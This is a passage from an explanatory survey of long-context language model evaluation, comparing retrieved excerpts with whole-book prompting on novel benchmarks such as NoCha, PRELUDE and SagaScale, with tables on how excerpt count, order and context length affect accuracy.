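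In NoCha, the option to decline would not raise pair accuracy, because only TRUE and FALSE can earn credit, but it would make the remaining answers more reliable. If GPT-4o, given five excerpts, had declined to judge exactly those pairs in which it answered FALSE to both claims, it would have judged only 382 pairs but got 282 of them (74%) right. A real model would choose less well, sometimes declining when it had enough evidence and still giving confident wrong answers when an excerpt supports a claim that a later chapter shows to be false.

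Asking about both versions of a claim is another way to detect missing evidence. When GPT-4o gave opposite labels to the two claims in a pair, it was right 86% of the time with five excerpts, 92% with 50 and 96% with the whole book. If the labels are identical, one of them is wrong, and a user could search again or give the model the full text. With five excerpts, GPT-4o gave identical labels to about two-thirds of the pairs. NoCha's annotators knew the books when they wrote these pairs, but a user who doesn't know what happened would have to write a plain negation, which might not work as well.

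## How the number and order of excerpts affect the model

Raising k can reduce accuracy, because the model has to find the evidence in a longer prompt. This can happen even though evidence recall never falls as k rises, since the top 50 excerpts include the top 25.

### Why accuracy can fall while recall rises

A good ranking puts the most promising excerpts first. Each further excerpt is less likely to contain evidence than the ones above it, and more likely to be a distractor. These made-up figures show how the two effects combine:

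| k | Evidence is among the excerpts | Model uses it correctly | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| 25 | 80% | 90% | 72.0% |
| 50 | 88% | 85% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 92% | 75% | 69.0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it and leaves out lucky guesses. Adding excerpts raises accuracy as long as recall grows by a larger proportion than the model's reading accuracy falls. Going from 50 to 100 excerpts raises recall by about a twentieth of its value but lowers reading accuracy by about an eighth, so overall accuracy falls.

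The curve rises and falls smoothly because it averages over many claims whose evidence ranks at different places. A single claim doesn't follow it. If the scene in which Nusis fails ranks 30th, excerpts 6 to 29 are only distractors, the 30th makes a correct answer possible, and the rest are distractors.

More text can also correct an error caused by a distractor. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes a question about which of two search methods worked better in a research paper. With 10,000 tokens of excerpts, the model received a description of the worse method and answered that it was the better one. With a larger token budget, the model also received the comparison of the two methods and answered correctly.

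### Why better searches find worse distractors

Distractors do more harm the more they resemble an answer. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave four models increasing numbers of Wikipedia excerpts for questions from Natural Questions. When the embedding model e5 ranked the excerpts, every model's accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or slipped only slightly. Yet e5 was the better search method, with 90% recall in its top 40 excerpts, compared with 73% for BM25.

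BM25 might need more excerpts to find the same evidence. To separate this from the effect of distractors, Jin and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every prompt contained one excerpt with the answer, so recall was always 100%. Accuracy generally fell as they added distractors, and those retrieved by e5 lowered it more than those retrieved by BM25 or chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random distractors but not with highly ranked ones.

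Novels contain many convincing distractors. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test with a question about Stannis Baratheon. The model is given the fact it needs alongside true facts about Robert, Renly and Joffrey Baratheon, so it gets the answer wrong if it matches only the surname.

Distractors probably become less convincing further down the ranking. The 300th-ranked excerpt from a novel may share nothing with the claim except a character's name. This could be why accuracy often levels off at a large k instead of falling sharply.

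### Where accuracy peaks on novels

Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (2024), in *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*, measured the rise and fall on novels from ∞Bench, a benchmark of very long texts. The texts average more than 140,000 words. They used the En.QA questions, which ask for short written answers, and the En.MC questions, which are multiple choice. They cut each text into 128-token excerpts, ranked the excerpts with an embedding model and put the chosen ones back in book order, a method they call order-preserving RAG.

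Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of two open-weight models, did best with 16,000 tokens of excerpts on both sets. The 70B model peaked at 48,000 tokens on En.QA and 32,000 on En.MC. In a book of 190,000 tokens, these peaks amount to about 8% of the text for the smaller model and between 17% and 25% for the larger one. Yu, Xu and Akkiraju suggest that the larger model is better at telling relevant excerpts from distractors. The larger model's scores decline modestly after the peak. On En.MC, it scored 88.65% with 24,000 tokens and 85.59% with 48,000, a difference of about seven questions.

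*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* reports fuller results on En.MC, which has 229 questions in that study. Its method, DOS RAG (for "document's original structure"), also puts the excerpts back in book order. Each excerpt is at most 100 tokens long, and each figure is the average of five runs.

| Tokens of excerpts | GPT-4o, ranked order | GPT-4o, book order | GPT-4o-mini, ranked order | GPT-4o-mini, book order |
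|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| 5,000 | 82.6% | 85.9% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| 20,000 | 86.9% | 91.4% | 77.0% | 83.6% |
| 30,000 | 87.8% | 93.1% | 77.8% | 82.5% |
| 40,000 | 86.6% | 91.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% |

With the excerpts in book order, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy peaks at 10,000 tokens, and that of the stronger model, GPT-4o, again peaks later, at 30,000. GPT-4o's drop after the peak is 1.2 points, or fewer than three questions, so it could be noise. GPT-4o-mini's decline is more convincing because its accuracy falls at three steps in a row.

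On NarrativeQA, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, which here measures how many words its answers share with the reference answers, levelled off instead. It was 22.1 with 20,000 and 30,000 tokens and 22.0 with 40,000. On QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, which have little room for distractors, accuracy with excerpts in book order kept rising up to the largest budget.

These peaks fit the NoCha results, in which GPT-4o was still improving at 50 excerpts, or about 18,000 tokens. BM25 also retrieved those excerpts, and its distractors did less harm than e5's in the Wikipedia test.

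### Putting the excerpts back in book order

In Yu, Xu and Akkiraju's experiments, putting the excerpts back in book order made little difference with eight excerpts but a large difference with many more. With 128 excerpts, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's F1 on En.QA from 38.40 to 44.43. With 192, it raised accuracy on En.MC from 81.22% to 88.65%, or about 17 more correct answers.

One likely reason is that a larger selection contains more neighbouring excerpts. A book of 190,000 tokens has about 1,500 excerpts of 128 tokens. If a program picked k of them at random, it would pick about k × (k − 1) / 1,500 neighbouring pairs on average, which is 0.04 pairs for eight excerpts and 11 for 128. A real search should pick neighbours more often, because excerpts from the same scene tend to match the same query. Book order joins neighbouring excerpts back into continuous text, whereas ranked order can put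 the end of a conversation thousands of tokens before its beginning.

In the DOS RAG results, the effect of order also depends on the amount of retrieved text. At 1,500 tokens, ranked order scored slightly higher than book order with both models, but at 30,000, book order scored about five points higher. On NarrativeQA, the F1 gain from book order grew from 1.2 points at 1,500 tokens to 2.7 at 30,000. That test had 10,391 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

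The study also compared DOS RAG with two pipelines that are more complex. RAPTOR groups related excerpts, has a language model summarise each group, then groups and summarises the summaries, so that a search can return either original text or a summary. ReadAgent divides the book into pages, summarises each one and lets the model choose which pages to reread in full. With GPT-4o on En.MC, RAPTOR scored 85.0% at 30,000 tokens, eight points below DOS RAG. ReadAgent scored 90.3% but used an average of 86,000 tokens per question.

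The summaries seem to have lowered RAPTOR's scores. The ranked-order pipeline in the table is RAPTOR without its summaries, and it scored higher at every budget. A summary can omit the detail needed to answer a question. But GPT-4o-mini wrote RAPTOR's summaries even when GPT-4o answered the questions, so a stronger summariser might have narrowed the gap.

### Invented prequels

Book order had the opposite effect in a task closer to claim verification. For *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) had two language models invent episodes from the lives of 40 characters, set before their books begin. Four annotators, each working on books they knew well, then judged whether the 795 episodes were consistent with the 13 books or contradicted them.

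Some contradictions depend on a single line. In one episode, Eustace Scrubb from *The Chronicles of Narnia* is born in London, but in the novel he is born in Cambridge. Others depend on the whole story. In another episode, Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* studies an ancient Indian medical text. The annotators judged this a contradiction partly because he never shows medical expertise in the novel. According to the paper, 88% of the episodes need evidence from more than one part of the book.

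The models received the top 40 excerpts of 500 tokens each, ranked by an embedding model. GPT-4o scored 62.9 with the excerpts in ranked order and 60.1 with them in book order. Each score is the average of the F1 for consistent episodes and the F1 for contradictory ones. GPT-4o did worse with either more or less than about 20,000 tokens of excerpts, although Yu, Chung and colleagues tested this on only 100 episodes. People scored 81.7 on the same 100 episodes.

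Retrieval also made GPT-4o much more likely to label episodes contradictory. The published F1 scores imply that it did so for about 26% of the episodes with no text from the book and 59% with the 40 excerpts, while the annotators labelled 45% contradictory. With excerpts, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled nearly three-quarters of the episodes contradictory. Yu, Chung and colleagues found that the models' reasoning became overly critical and focused on minor or debatable inconsistencies.

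This resembles GPT-4o's tendency to reject true NoCha claims when it had only a few excerpts, but the cause may be different. A better search could find support for a true NoCha claim, because the claim describes something in the book. An invented episode isn't in the book, so even a perfect search can show only that nothing conflicts with it, and a model that requires positive support will reject it.

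Putting the excerpts in book order hardly changed this bias. GPT-4o still called about 58% of the episodes contradictory, but based on the F1 scores, it gave about 22 fewer correct answers.

### Why book order helped in one test and hurt in another

Chance may explain the 2.8-point drop in accuracy in *PRELUDE*. If two runs on 795 episodes are treated as independent, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The benefit of book order has stronger support because it appeared with three models and on several sets of questions.

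If the drop is real, excerpt length explains it better than the choice of model, since both *PRELUDE* and the DOS RAG study used GPT-4o. A 400-token scene takes up at least four 100-token excerpts, which ranked order can scatter across the prompt. A 500-token excerpt may contain the entire scene, so restoring book order would help less.

The tasks differ too. A question about why a character acted in a certain way may depend on what happened first. A model may need only one conflicting fact to reject an invented episode, in which case it helps to rank that fact near the top. Yu, Chung and colleagues similarly attribute the drop to book order ignoring relevance. Their ranking was probably also more informative, because their embedding model has 8 billion parameters, compared with 109 million for the one in the DOS RAG study. Sorting by position discards more useful information when the ranking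 is good.

Neither study varied these factors separately. Trying both orders with 100-token and 500-token excerpts on each task would show whether excerpt length matters.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, provide some support for putting relevant text first. They planted facts in long texts assembled from book snippets and retrieved enough lines to include all the evidence. They gave four models the same lines in two orders, one ranked by an embedding model and the other by a stronger ranking model. The stronger ranking raised accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons and lowered it in two. Each comparison had only eight questions, and the surrounding text had no continuous plot that book order could preserve.

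Some pipelines reorder the excerpts because models often make better use of the beginning and end of a prompt than of the middle. Jin and colleagues placed the best excerpts at both ends, so that they were ranked 1, 3, 5, ..., 6, 4, 2. Compared with plain ranked order, this helped consistently when there were many excerpts but made almost no difference when there were few. Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, put the best excerpts last, next to the question.

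With only a few excerpts, choosing the right ones may matter more than arranging them. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had a program score documents for relevance and keep the best. Most of the benefit came from this selection, and leaving the selected documents in their initial search order worked at least as well as sorting them by score. But order can still matter in small sets. *Rank4Gen* (2026) retrieved five documents per question, tried every order of the relevant ones, and found that accuracy varied substantially.

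In a test on patient records in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), sorting BM25's results by date lowered accuracy from 2.4% to 1.2%. The model failed almost completely in both cases, so the test adds little evidence about the effect of order.

The DOS RAG results suggest that GPT-4o lost a few points on NoCha by reading the excerpts in ranked order. But NoCha's excerpts are closer in length to those in *PRELUDE*, and both tasks ask the model to accept or reject a statement, so the loss may have been smaller or zero.

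### Whether stronger models still have a peak

In Banerjee and colleagues' main retrieval test, newer models kept improving as the number of excerpts (k) rose to 200. The test has 50 questions, each requiring two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. An embedding model ranked the excerpts, which were 256 tokens each, so 200 excerpts come to about 51,000 tokens.

| k | Questions with all evidence retrieved | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
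|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| 25 | 44% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| 100 | 64% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |

Each question is worth two points, so small changes between steps mean little, but the overall gains of 20 to 44 points are too large to dismiss. These gains don't prove that the peak has disappeared, because the share of questions with complete evidence rose from 64% to 90% between k = 100 and k = 200, which could outweigh considerable harm from distractors. A decline might begin only once the prompt contains almost all the evidence, and the test stops at that point.

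In a separate run, Banerjee and colleagues asked the models to cite the lines behind their answers. The share of questions answered correctly with complete citations fell as k grew, from 34% at k = 4 to 22% at k = 200 for GPT-5, and from 26% to 12% for Sonnet 4.5. The scoring probably exaggerates this decline. At k = 4, only 14% of questions had all their evidence in the excerpts, so GPT-5 could reach 34% only if the scoring ignored facts the search had missed. Models given few excerpts therefore needed to cite fewer lines.

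Results from other 2026 studies differ on where answer quality peaks. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a larger k retrieved the right excerpt more often, but answer quality was highest at k = 3. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports peaks at k = 3 and k = 5 in two specialist scientific fields. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which searches collections of writing by a single author, answers kept improving from k = 5 to k = 15, even though a growing share of the excerpts were on the right theme but contained no evidence. These collections resemble novels in that many excerpts share the same subjects.

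The number of facts a question needs may explain part of this disagreement. If one excerpt contains the answer, a good search ranks it near the top, and further excerpts can only distract the model. Recall keeps rising over many more excerpts when a question needs four facts from four articles. By this reasoning, accuracy should peak at a small k for sentence-scope claims about a novel and at a large k for global claims.

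Accuracy may also level off at a larger token budget now than it did in 2024. In Yue and colleagues' tests on MuSiQue, Gemini 1.5 Flash gained little from documents added beyond about 10,000 tokens. In *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, answering in a single call, improved from 18% with a budget of 1,000 tokens to about 40% with 42,000. The questions differ, so the two results show only that a newer small model can still benefit from a 42,000-token budget.

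Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether highly ranked distractors still do more harm than ordinary text. They compared retrieved lines with unsearched text of about the same length, and both contained the planted evidence. GPT-5's scores with the two differed by at most six points, while GPT-4.1 scored 9 to 34 points lower with the retrieved lines. GPT-5 seems much less sensitive to this kind of distractor, although finding a planted fact is easier than judging a global claim about a novel.

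Harder distractors still affect recent models. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) mixed the correct evidence with outdated, irrelevant and fabricated documents. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with the correct evidence alone, and no method of ranking, filtering or organising the mixture restored that score. Two other recent models showed the same problem. In a novel, a character's lie, such as Tyson's, can mislead a model in a similar way to a fabricated document.

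## What goes wrong when the model reads the whole book

A model that has the whole book in its prompt has all the evidence, so its mistakes come from how it reads. GPT-4o got 273 of its 617 NoCha pairs wrong with the whole book in its prompt. A model can miss the deciding passage, confuse two characters or events, or do worse because the prompt is long. The cause is sometimes clear from the model's explanation, but not from a TRUE or FALSE answer alone.

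### Missed passages and mixed-up events

Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the true claim that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child, on the grounds that the novel never settles who the father is. It used the 1966 chapters, which leave two possible fathers, but not John's confession decades later, even though the confession was in the prompt. A search that missed the confession would have led to the same answer.

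Claude 3.5 Sonnet found evidence that Clover, the ghost in *Inheritance*, is benevolent, but didn't draw that conclusion. It noted that she plays music and helps Sonya, then rejected the claim because the book doesn't explicitly call her entirely benevolent.

Claude 3 Opus confused two events in John Brownlow's thriller *Assassin Eighteen*. It correctly accepted a claim about a conversation on Sigrid's boat in Part 8, but its explanation stated incorrectly that two other characters, Rachel and Vilmos, had just pulled Kat from the water. Sigrid rescues Kat in Part 8. The rescue by Rachel and Vilmos comes near the end of Part 11.

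GPT-4o correctly rejected the claim that Grace called Levi to dispose of a body, and quoted the line that refutes it. It also quoted a sentence that isn't in the book, about Tyson clamping his hands around her neck.

NoCha gives credit for a correct label even if the explanation is wrong. Karpinska and colleagues report that three of them checked 293 explanations of correct labels, all about books they had read, and found errors in 95. The error rate was 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o, 28.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 45.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Pair accuracy may therefore overstate how well these models read, although a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Claude 3 Opus used quotation marks in half of its responses, whether the label was right or wrong, so quotations don't guarantee a correct answer either.

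Invented worlds seem to make books harder for models to understand. With the whole book, GPT-4o got 70.3% of pairs right for historical fiction, 59.0% for contemporary fiction and 44.2% for speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on general knowledge when a story is set in the real world. With 50 retrieved excerpts instead of the whole book, GPT-4o got 45.9% right for speculative fiction, but that figure includes the very long fantasy novels on which retrieval did unusually well, so it isn't directly comparable with the 44.2%.

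### One story or the whole collection

The evidence needed to judge a claim about a novel may be anywhere in the book, so researchers can't safely give a model only the relevant part. They can do this with a collection of separate stories. Karpinska and colleagues used four collections, three of short stories and one of essays, with 69 pairs of claims that each concern a single piece. The models judged each claim twice, once with only the relevant piece (about 8,500 tokens on average) and once with the entire collection (81,000 to 129,000 tokens).

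GPT-4o scored 65.2% with the single story, 56.9% with the whole collection, and 56.5% with the top 50 BM25 excerpts. The whole-collection score covers only 51 pairs, but the other two cover all 69. The missing 18 pairs are about *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, which at 129,293 tokens was slightly too long for GPT-4o's context window.

The paper also breaks down the results by each story's position in the collection, and adding up those counts gives scores for the same 51 pairs with the single story and with the whole collection. GPT-4o scored 70.6% with the single story and 13.7 points lower with the whole collection, a larger drop than the 8.3 points between the headline figures.

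| Model | Pairs | One story | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 70.6% (36) | 56.9% (29) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51 | 54.9% (28) | 39.2% (20) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69 | 63.8% (44) | 37.7% (26) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 50.7% (35) | 39.1% (27) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43 | 55.8% (24) | 53.5% (23) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44 | 40.9% (18) | 40.9% (18) |

Four of the six models scored lower with the extra text, while the two Gemini models scored about the same either way. The samples are small. GPT-4o had a net loss of seven pairs. If it lost seven and gained none, a difference that large would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If it gained some pairs and lost more than seven, the evidence would be weaker. Claude 3 Opus's net loss of 18 pairs is hard to attribute to chance, whichever pairs it got right in each condition.

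Karpinska and colleagues also report results for 25 pairs that every model judged in every condition. On these, GPT-4o scored 72.0% with the single story and 48.0% with the whole collection. With BM25 retrieval, it scored 52.0% at k = 5, 68.0% at k = 25 and 72.0% at k = 50. Retrieval at k = 50 therefore matched the single-story score, a much better result for retrieval than the headline figures show. But the difference between 72% and 48% is six pairs, and the pair counts imply that all 25 come from one book, Uche Okonkwo's *A Kind of Madness*.

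The test favors retrieval more than a novel would. Each story has its own characters, so BM25 can use their names to find the right story. The stories in *A Kind of Madness* average about 8,100 tokens, or roughly 22 excerpts, so the top 50 could contain an entire story. But a model can probably ignore unrelated stories more easily than the other chapters of a novel, which feature the same people, so surrounding text could do more harm in a novel.

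### Stories near the start, middle or end

The same breakdown gives some evidence about position. These figures combine all six models:

| Position of the story in the collection | One story | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 61.6% (101 of 164) | 43.9% (72 of 164) |
| Middle third | 58.6% (51 of 87) | 39.1% (34 of 87) |
| Last third | 43.4% (33 of 76) | 48.7% (37 of 76) |

When the models read the whole collection, they scored 18 to 20 points lower on stories in the first two thirds but no lower on stories in the last third. The prompt puts the claim after the text, so the last stories are closest to it. The result only partly fits the usual finding that models use both the beginning and the end of a prompt better than the middle, because here scores fell as much for stories at the beginning as for those in the middle.

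The evidence is weak, because the last third has only 16 different pairs, which the table counts once for each model that judged them. Those pairs were also the hardest even with the single story, so the models had less accuracy to lose. GPT-4o doesn't show the pattern, since it lost three pairs in the first third and two in each of the others. Karpinska and colleagues did not analyse position in depth because they had so few pairs.

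### Length without distraction

Replacing a collection with one story removes distracting text, but it also shortens the prompt. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler. In the first experiment, they put the evidence first, then essays by the programmer Paul Graham, then the question.

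The researchers used four kinds of problem. In VarSum, which they wrote, the model is given the values of 50 variables and must add three of them. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and HumanEval has tasks that require writing short programs.

In a separate run, the model had to repeat the evidence and the question word for word, and only exact copies counted. On MMLU, the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B copied 97.0% of the problems exactly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler. Yet its accuracy at answering them fell from 63.2% without filler to 39.0% with it. The model could still find the evidence but used it less well.

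"Perfect retrieval" is too strong for some of the other results. On VarSum, Llama's rate of exact copying fell by 17 points at 30,000 tokens, so it sometimes failed to reproduce the evidence, but its accuracy fell much further, from 96% to 11%.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with whitespace, which contains almost nothing to distract a model. In another version, they masked the filler so the model couldn't use it, but kept the evidence and the question just as far apart. Finally, they put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence came directly before the question. The table gives the change in Llama's accuracy at 30,000 tokens of filler, in percentage points.

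| Filler | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Whitespace between evidence and question | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Whitespace before the evidence | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |

Comparing the rows gives a rough estimate of each effect. On VarSum, putting whitespace before the evidence lowered the score by 20 points, separating the evidence from the question lowered it by another 28, and replacing the whitespace with essays lowered it by another 37. On MMLU, the same three steps lowered the score by about 19, 1 and 4 points, so most of the loss came from length alone. Distraction mattered most on VarSum, perhaps because the model has to pick three values out of 50 and add them correctly.

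The masked version, which is harder to interpret, gives the model the same words as the short problem and changes only the distance between them. On three of the four tasks, this hurt performance about as much as the essays did, or more. Du and colleagues link the loss to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards certain positions in a prompt. If that is the cause, the loss is a weakness of particular models, and different training could reduce it.

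Larger commercial models were much less sensitive. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum, 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost less than 4 on MMLU and HumanEval. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, however, so the model may have failed to answer in the requested form. Du and colleagues didn't test whether the commercial models could copy the evidence, because these models sometimes refused to recite it.

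The longest filler was less than a quarter as long as an average NoCha novel, and none of the tasks involved a story, so it is uncertain how much length alone contributed to GPT-4o's errors on NoCha.

Comparing books of different lengths also doesn't settle whether long input lowers accuracy. In NoCha, a book's length had almost no correlation with whole-book accuracy for GPT-4o (−0.02) or Claude 3 Opus (−0.09). But different books have different claims, and even the shortest book has 49,000 tokens, so any harm from the first 30,000 tokens would affect all of them. The small model Phi-3-mini had a correlation of −0.57 with the standard prompt but 0.12 with a simpler one.

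Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from that copy in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Shortening the prompt can't explain the whole gain, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler. On one set of questions about collections of documents, GPT-4o improved from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000 tokens.

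This method is a form of retrieval in which the model does the searching. It should work for a novel when the model can identify the evidence as it reads. If a clue only makes sense after a later chapter, the model would have to connect the clue to that chapter before it could select it for copying.

### Planted sentences and real stories

A model can find a planted sentence almost every time and still judge claims about a novel poorly. Karpinska and colleagues compared models' NoCha results with published needle-in-a-haystack scores at 128,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on the basic needle test and averaged 89.6% over eight variants, but got only 40.2% of NoCha pairs right. Command R, an open-weight model, scored 98.0% on the basic test and averaged 84.8% over the variants, but did worse than guessing on NoCha. The needle tests used an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, but that is unlikely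 to explain such a large gap.

Even the NoCha claims that can be checked against only a sentence or two of the book are much harder than finding a planted sentence. The six commercial models judged both claims correctly in an average of 59.8% of these pairs. This is stricter than scoring each claim separately, but if a model's errors on the two claims were independent, it would correspond to about 77% accuracy on single claims, which is still far from 100%.

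Synthetic tests help rank models. Five of the models rank in the same order on NoCha as on RULER, a set of tests that includes planted sentences and other artificial tasks. Their RULER scores run from 94.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 43.3% for Phi-3-mini. But Gemini scored only 48.1% on NoCha, so a high synthetic score is a poor guide to how many claims a model will judge correctly.

Developers have often relied on such tests to support their claims about long context windows. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) lists the long-context results that developers had published for ten models. Amazon had published results from a needle test and a summarisation test for Nova Pro and Nova Lite, but no long-context results for Nova Premier, which has a window of a million tokens.

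### How far newer models have improved

By February 2025, the best NoCha score had risen from GPT-4o's 55.8% to 67.4%. *CLIPPER* reports the higher score for o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The model still got about a third of the pairs wrong.

In the same paper, the researchers had language models write chapter outlines of 479 books and then write true and false claims based on those outlines and on book summaries. Training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these claims raised its score on similar claims about other books from 27.9% to 76.0%, but raised its NoCha score only from 16.5% to 32.2%. The researchers think the gap arises because human readers write claims about details that outlines often leave out.

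*Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) presents a more demanding test, using 292 passages of literary criticism selected from the *RELiC* dataset, each with a quotation removed. The model received the whole novel, which averaged about 85,500 tokens, and had to supply the missing quotation.

| Model | Correct quotations, all 292 passages |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% |
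| GPT-4.1 | 51.0% |
| o3 | 50.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% |

With a prompt that asked for an explanation first, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o. An embedding model that returned its single best match got only 4.5% right. That isn't a fair test of RAG, because no language model read a larger set of excerpts and chose among them.

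On a subset of 40 passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.5% (25 of 40). Human expert performance is 55.0% (22 of 40) in the paper's text and results table, but 50% in its abstract. The human figure comes from one person, a researcher with a degree in English literature who had read the novels and could search their text. The researcher took about 12 minutes per passage, and Gemini took 45 seconds. A lead of three passages over one reader is too small to show that the model reads better than experts do.

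Answer length may also have favoured the models. Thai and Iyyer scored answers by their overlap with the missing quotation, so a longer answer had more chance of containing the right sentence. On the 40 passages, Gemini's answers averaged 3.0 times the length of that quotation, and the researcher's averaged 2.1 times.

Some of the remaining errors were about interpretation. One critic calls Roger Chillingworth, in *The Scarlet Letter*, a figure out of melodrama. The missing quotation describes horror twisting across his face "like a snake" when he recognises Hester Prynne. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a description of his uneven shoulders instead. The human reader considered that passage too but rejected it as less melodramatic. In other cases, the scoring may be too strict. For a passage about *Frankenstein*, Gemini and the reader independently chose the same plausible quotation,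 which was marked wrong because the critic had used another.

Fiction.liveBench tests models on stories from a website for amateur writers. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories, and answering them requires a model to follow the order of events, infer unstated facts and keep track of what characters know. In mid-2025, according to The Decoder, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 90% at lengths up to 192,000 tokens. OpenAI's o3 made no errors up to 8,000 tokens, but its score fell sharply at 192,000. Its 200,000-token context window also had to hold its reasoning and answer, so it may have run out of room.

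Longer texts don't always produce lower scores. On *LongBench v2*, a benchmark with texts of up to two million words, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.2% on texts below 32,000 words, 56.3% on those between 32,000 and 128,000, and 71.0% on longer ones. Each group has different questions, so the ones about the longest texts may have been easier.

### Current models

The million-token context windows of recent models can hold several novels, but the newest results at these lengths come mainly from artificial tasks. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with prompts of 512,000 to a million. An average NoCha novel is half as long as the shortest of these prompts, so such a model should no longer have difficulty finding a planted item in a book.

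Tasks that require several steps still get harder with length. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a long list of links between points in a network. In its "Parents" task, the model finds the points that link directly to a given point, while in its "BFS" task it follows links outward step by step. Citing Anthropic's own results, Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents in the million-token set. On BFS, its score fell from 91.1 in the 256,000-token set to 79.4 in the million-token set, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1.

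Judging a global claim about a novel also requires a model to connect several pieces of evidence, but a character's motive may not be explicit in the way a network link is. The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page compares that model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on coding, science, computer use and office work, but not on understanding a novel. The gains from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that current models would make fewer of the errors NoCha exposed in 2024, but high scores on tests with planted items and network links can't show how many fewer.

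## Direct comparisons on novels and other long texts

A model's ability to read whole books favours full-context prompting only if the same model does worse with excerpts. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 12 models 1,124 questions about 103 novels. Each model answered with three excerpts, with up to eight rounds of searching, and with the whole book. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest reader, got 50.1% right with three excerpts, 60.6% with searching and 79.6% with the whole book.

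### Writing hard questions about famous novels

The collection has 77 English novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens and 26 Chinese novels averaging more than 320,000. The English novels are about twice as long as those in NoCha. Many are classics, such as *Middlemarch* and *Moby-Dick*, so the models had probably seen the books and their plot summaries in training.

Du and colleagues used such summaries to write the questions. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a section of a novel's page on Wikipedia, or on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, together with matching excerpts from the book. They told it to write a question that draws on several passages and has a short, definite answer. One question is what event lets Toad escape after he confesses to the engine driver; the answer is that the train passes through a tunnel. (The paper lists this example under *Oliver Twist*, but Toad is a character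 in *The Wind in the Willows*.) The tested models didn't get the summaries.

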